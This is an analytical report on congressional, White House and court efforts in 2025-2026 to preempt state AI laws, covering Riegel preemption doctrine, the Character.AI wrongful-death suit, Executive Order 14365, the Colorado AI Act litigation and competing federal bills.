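Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that preempting state AI laws could do more damage than supporters realized. He said it would also displace the common law under which injured people sue, unless Congress explicitly preserved it. He relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

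A catheter ruptured in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery in 1996. He and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York common law, alleging faults in the device's design, labeling and manufacture. A federal statute barred states from imposing "any requirement" on a medical device that was "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. The statute did not mention lawsuits, but the Supreme Court held that it barred the Riegels' claims, by a vote of 8 to 1 (Congressional Research Service, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, 2012).

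The Court first found that federal law set requirements for this catheter, because the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed and approved its design before it went on sale. It then held that common-law duties are "requirements" too. A jury that found the catheter badly designed would in effect be telling the manufacturer to make it differently from the version the agency had approved. The Riegels argued that New York's negligence rules covered all products, not just medical devices, but the Court rejected this.

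*Riegel* supports Johnson's main point that Congress can bar lawsuits without mentioning them, but he overstated how automatic this is. The result depended on the word "requirement" and on a specific federal standard. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let similar claims go forward because the federal rules were too general. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a boat safety statute displacing state "law or regulation" did not bar common-law claims.

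### Megan Garcia's suit

Johnson applied the argument to Megan Garcia, who attended the hearing. Her son Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes allegations that he became dependent on the app and had romantic and sexual exchanges with its characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, with claims including product liability, wrongful death and violations of Florida's deceptive and unfair trade practices statute.

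On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its defects rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled.

The House passed the moratorium the day after Conway's order. If it had become law, the company could have argued that a verdict against it would regulate an AI system, and that the clause listed "civil liability" among the things states could not impose. Garcia could have replied that the ban covered only a "law or regulation", as in the boat case, and that Florida's negligence rules apply to other products as well as chatbots. Her claim under the trade practices statute would have depended more on the exception for generally applicable laws, because a statute is plainly a law. She would have had a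 good chance of keeping both claims, but only after litigating what the clause meant. Richards warned that technology companies would raise this defense in every lawsuit, making each one more expensive.

A federal framework could have been worse for Garcia. Congress could have required a federal agency to approve the safety design of companion chatbots and barred any state "requirement" that differed. If the agency had then approved Character.AI's design, *Riegel* would probably have blocked a claim that the design was defective. Garcia might still have sued over a departure from the approved design, because the Court left open "parallel" claims based on violations of federal rules. A ban on all state "requirements" without a federal standard would have been worse still, because she would have had no federal rule to enforce.

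Goldman made a similar point about Conway's ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, but he feared that such suits could "extinguish the AI industry." He thought the proposed moratorium might reduce that risk, depending on its final wording.

Issa answered Johnson at the end of the hearing. He asked Frazier to confirm that the common law would remain with the states unless Congress "expressly" overrode it, and Frazier said it would, "absent very clear language". That answer was too reassuring, because the statute in *Riegel* preempted common-law claims without expressly mentioning common law. Issa also said that Congress had never preempted state product liability laws, but it had done so for many medical devices.

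His proposed solution was sounder than his account of the law. He suggested that Congress "clearly carve around" common law, and he told the bereaved families in the room that no law it passed should block any causes of action they might have. A savings clause could achieve most of this. Richards did not accept the carve-out as sufficient and said states should also be able to experiment with their own laws. Issa replied, "I fully agree with you," which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about a thousand state bills.

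### Baumgartner's bill and the promised markups

Baumgartner had introduced his American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, H.R. 5388, on 16 September, two days before the hearing. He attended, but the transcript records no question from him, and nobody mentioned his bill by name.

In a press release, Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office presented H.R. 5388 as a national framework that would stop "California or Brussels" from writing the rules. The bill would set almost no rules for AI companies. It would bar states and local governments for five years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. The ban would cover existing laws, although the office called it a moratorium on new mandates. Within 30 days of enactment, the president would have to send Congress an action plan that included advice on whether to extend the ban.

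Much of the bill's wording came from the moratorium the Senate had rejected, including the troublesome "and" between its exceptions. Read literally, the bill therefore does not exempt the consumer protection laws that Baumgartner's office said it would preserve. A separate clause protects generally applicable criminal laws, but no clause does the same for civil laws, and the bill again bars states from imposing "civil liability". Garcia would have faced the same dispute under this bill as under the House moratorium. The bill does not contain the carve-out that Issa promised the families.

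Baumgartner's bill was still in committee in August 2026. The last step that Plural Policy records is a referral to a subcommittee on oversight and investigations on 19 December 2025. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5388* (2026) lists no cosponsors, so none of Baumgartner's fellow Judiciary Republicans had signed on.

Searches found no record of the markups that Issa announced, so it is unclear whether they took place. He did not say which bills they would cover, and the only one he named as ready to move dealt with deepfakes and digital likenesses, not with preempting state AI laws in general.

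## Attempts at preemption after the moratorium, November 2025 to December 2026

### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana led the next attempt, which was to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense policy bill. Congress passes a version every year, so members attach provisions to it that might fail alone. The Byrd rule does not apply to the bill, but it needs the usual 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held fewer than 60 seats.

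House Republican leaders had not agreed on a text when Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* described the effort. Some proposals would have copied California's new frontier-model law into federal law, while others would have preempted a limited set of state laws, so it is hard to say which state laws a final version would have displaced.

Axios called the effort a long shot. Leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees were wary of putting the provision in a bill they had to pass. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sanders of Arkansas, defended the states' right to regulate. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, urged their party to oppose the whole defense bill if it contained a moratorium, telling colleagues that Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys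 general also wrote to Congress that month to oppose a federal ban on state AI regulation (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Congress passed the defense bill in December without the ban. The bill's AI provisions covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Judiciary Committee had no formal part in the attempt because the Armed Services committees handle the defense bill, and the Axios report mentions no Judiciary Republican.

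### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. At least two attempts at preemption in Congress had already failed, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

The order could not repeal any state law. An executive order is not a federal law. It instructs federal agencies, which still need authority from Congress to preempt state law. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, told Axios in response to an earlier draft that Trump had "no power to issue a royal edict canceling state laws".

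Trump could, however, direct agencies to work against those laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. Neither argument looks strong against most state AI laws, because California defeated the first in the pork case and few federal AI regulations exist to support the second.

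The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". The statement would give the commission's reading of the statute, which a court would have to accept for a state law to be preempted.

To put financial pressure on states, Trump returned to BEAD, the broadband program Cruz had used in the summer. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to their non-deployment funds, broadly the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law during the grant period. Cruz had wanted Congress to impose the condition by statute, but Trump had to rely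 on existing statutes, and his order limits the BEAD penalty to what federal law allows.

The BEAD penalty also depended on the Commerce Department publishing an evaluation that identified the onerous laws. The department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to do so. It had still not published the evaluation in the spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), so no state was yet on a published list that would have made it lose BEAD money.

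Section 8 of the order exempts state AI laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI, but only from the legislative proposal that the president's advisers were to write for Congress. It does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

### The Colorado case

The order singled out Colorado's AI act, claiming that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the act. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case about two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this request as the first federal move against a state AI law under the order.

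The department alleged that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups such as races or sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument did not rely on preemption, so if a court agreed, Colorado's act would be invalid whatever Congress had done about AI. But the argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risks and safety incidents.

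No court ruled on it before enforcement stopped. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement while legislators rewrote the act, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the category of "high-risk" systems. Companies will instead have transparency and documentation duties when automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers, and consumers will gain certain rights.

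Colorado had been reconsidering the act for two years, so the White House deserves only part of the credit for this retreat. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, notes that Polis invited changes when he signed the act in 2024 and that legislators delayed it in August 2025. It attributes most of the changes to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says the federal intervention made the legislature move faster at the end.

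The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may not be able to enforce it then. LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

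### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House released the legislative proposal that the order required. *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short list of recommendations with no bill text. It calls on Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set one "minimally burdensome" national standard, with no end date given.

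Under the White House framework, states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "inherently interstate". Frazier took the same position on development at the September hearing, but the White House would also restrict state rules on use. States could not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, though the framework does not define "undue". Screening job applicants is lawful without AI, so a state that required annual bias tests only for hiring software might have to defend that burden as reasonable.

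States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those against fraud, and their rules for their own agencies' use of AI. They would also keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, which largely addresses Massie's June 2025 complaint about data centers.

The December order said the proposal should not preempt state AI laws on child safety, but the framework preserves only "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. The order's exemption would have covered a state law written specifically for companion chatbots, but the framework might preempt it.

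On liability, the White House proposed that states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If a criminal used a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, a state could prosecute the criminal but could not fine the developer. A victim might still be able to sue the developer for negligence, depending on whether "penalize" covers awards of damages. The clause would probably not apply to Garcia's lawsuit, since she blamed the product itself and not another user's crime. But the White House also warned Congress against "open-ended liability" in child safety law, and its framework lacks the kind of express protection for common law that Issa had offered the families.

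The administration believes that training a model on copyrighted works is legal, but it wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. Congress could still let copyright holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, and could protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness.

### Jordan's joint statement

Jordan, Scalise, Speaker Mike Johnson, Guthrie and Science Committee chair Brian Babin of Texas issued a joint statement the same day, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). They called the White House document a "roadmap" and committed to working "across the aisle" on a national framework. They promised certainty for innovators, protection for consumers and attention to children's safety online.

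In the statement, Jordan committed to acting on a plan that includes preemption, but the statement itself does not mention state laws, preemption, liability or copyright. He did not say which state laws Congress should override or for how long. Still, the statement went further than anything he had said at the April 2025 hearing.

The Judiciary Committee had good reason to be involved because it could claim jurisdiction over the framework's proposals on copyright, antitrust and liability. Another proposal would have Congress give Americans a way to seek redress when federal agencies censor speech on AI platforms. This concern is similar to Jordan's complaint in April 2025 about the Federal Trade Commission and Twitter.

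### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, both members of Energy and Commerce, released the first detailed bill, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The two had disagreed over the moratorium a year earlier. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, including Peters, who had said in 2025 that a ten-year ban was too long.

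Section 121 would stop states and local governments from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists exceptions for generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The ban would expire after three years.

The draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Colorado could have kept its rules for employers that use hiring software. Garcia could have relied on the common-law exception for her negligence claim and the general-law exception for her claim under Florida's trade practices statute. The draft came closer to Issa's promise to the families than Baumgartner's bill did.

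The bill would have affected the states' frontier-model laws most. According to a document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The marking law shows how uncertain the line between development and use remained, because a watermark appears when somebody uses a model, but a company may have to build the marking into the model beforehand.

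In return, the draft would have set federal rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to:

- publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger;
- hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance.

Fines could reach $1 million a day, far above the caps in the state laws. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules, though the states would have lost the power to write their own.

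The liability provisions were more mixed than section 121 suggests. Auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Someone injured by that model could still sue the developer, but probably not the auditor who had approved its safety plan.

That immunity gave the Judiciary Committee a plausible claim to part of the bill. The committee had a stronger claim to the sections that would raise penalties in the federal mail, wire and bank fraud statutes, because House Rule X gives it jurisdiction over criminal proceedings. The official draft, House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), left the committee of referral blank, so it does not show whether Jordan's committee would have received part of the bill.

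### Objections from both sides

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" in a statement to Roll Call. He said the bill would turn the minimum standards states had set into a federal maximum. ARI had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state against preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states.

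In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because of its preemption. His objection is serious because he wanted Congress to pass a repaired version.

Other critics thought the federal rules went too far. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), although Trump had signed an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models that same week. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition among industry, civil society and labor groups. With House Democratic leaders also opposed, many observers doubted that the draft would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's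 *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

### The FRONTIER Act and the bills of late 2026

Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It kept the audits, incident reports and risk plans but dropped much of the rest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors still presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But supporters quoted by Capitol Releases welcomed its preemption as narrower than the June draft's.

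By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, as would two other major proposals in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, although the March framework had said Congress should not create a new rulemaking body for AI.

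A state could therefore keep a stricter frontier law under any of these bills, and companies would still have to comply with it. That gives up much of the uniformity Issa and Obernolte had wanted. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

### Judiciary beside Energy and Commerce and the White House

The main documents differ most on which state laws Congress should preempt. The June draft is the work of its sponsors, not an official position of the Energy and Commerce Committee.

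| | Energy and Commerce text, May 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | Jordan's joint statement, March 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | State laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions | All state rules on development; undue burdens on use | No position on state laws | State laws specifically on model development |
| Duration | Ten years | No end date | No position | Three years |
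| Liability | No AI-specific civil liability under state law | No state penalties for third parties' crimes | No position | Common-law remedies remain; auditors get immunity |
| Copyright | No provision | Courts decide whether training is legal | No position | No provision |

Guthrie also signed the joint statement, so its vagueness was not unique to Judiciary. But Energy and Commerce had already approved statutory text on preemption, and two of its members had since written a detailed alternative. Judiciary's closest equivalent was Baumgartner's five-year ban, which had no cosponsors. Issa had made a clear promise about common law in September 2025, but Jordan did not adopt it for the committee, and the joint statement did not include it.

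Judiciary's absence matters most on copyright, because no other House committee has a better claim to the subject. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the June draft omitted copyright and digital replicas, though both were White House priorities. A bill covering the whole March framework would have needed Judiciary to write those parts or let another committee write them.

### The November election

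Democrats won back the House majority in November 2026 (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026). Jordan will lose the chair when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because the majority party chairs every committee. On 13 November, Raskin asked fellow Democrats to support him as the next chair (Zimmermann, *Raskin asks colleagues to back him for House Judiciary Committee chairman*, 2026).

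Raskin, who defended the patchwork at the September 2025 hearing, would bring a different view of preemption to the job. Bills that have not passed by January expire with the old Congress, so Baumgartner would have to introduce the moratorium again in a House where Democrats decide which bills get a hearing.
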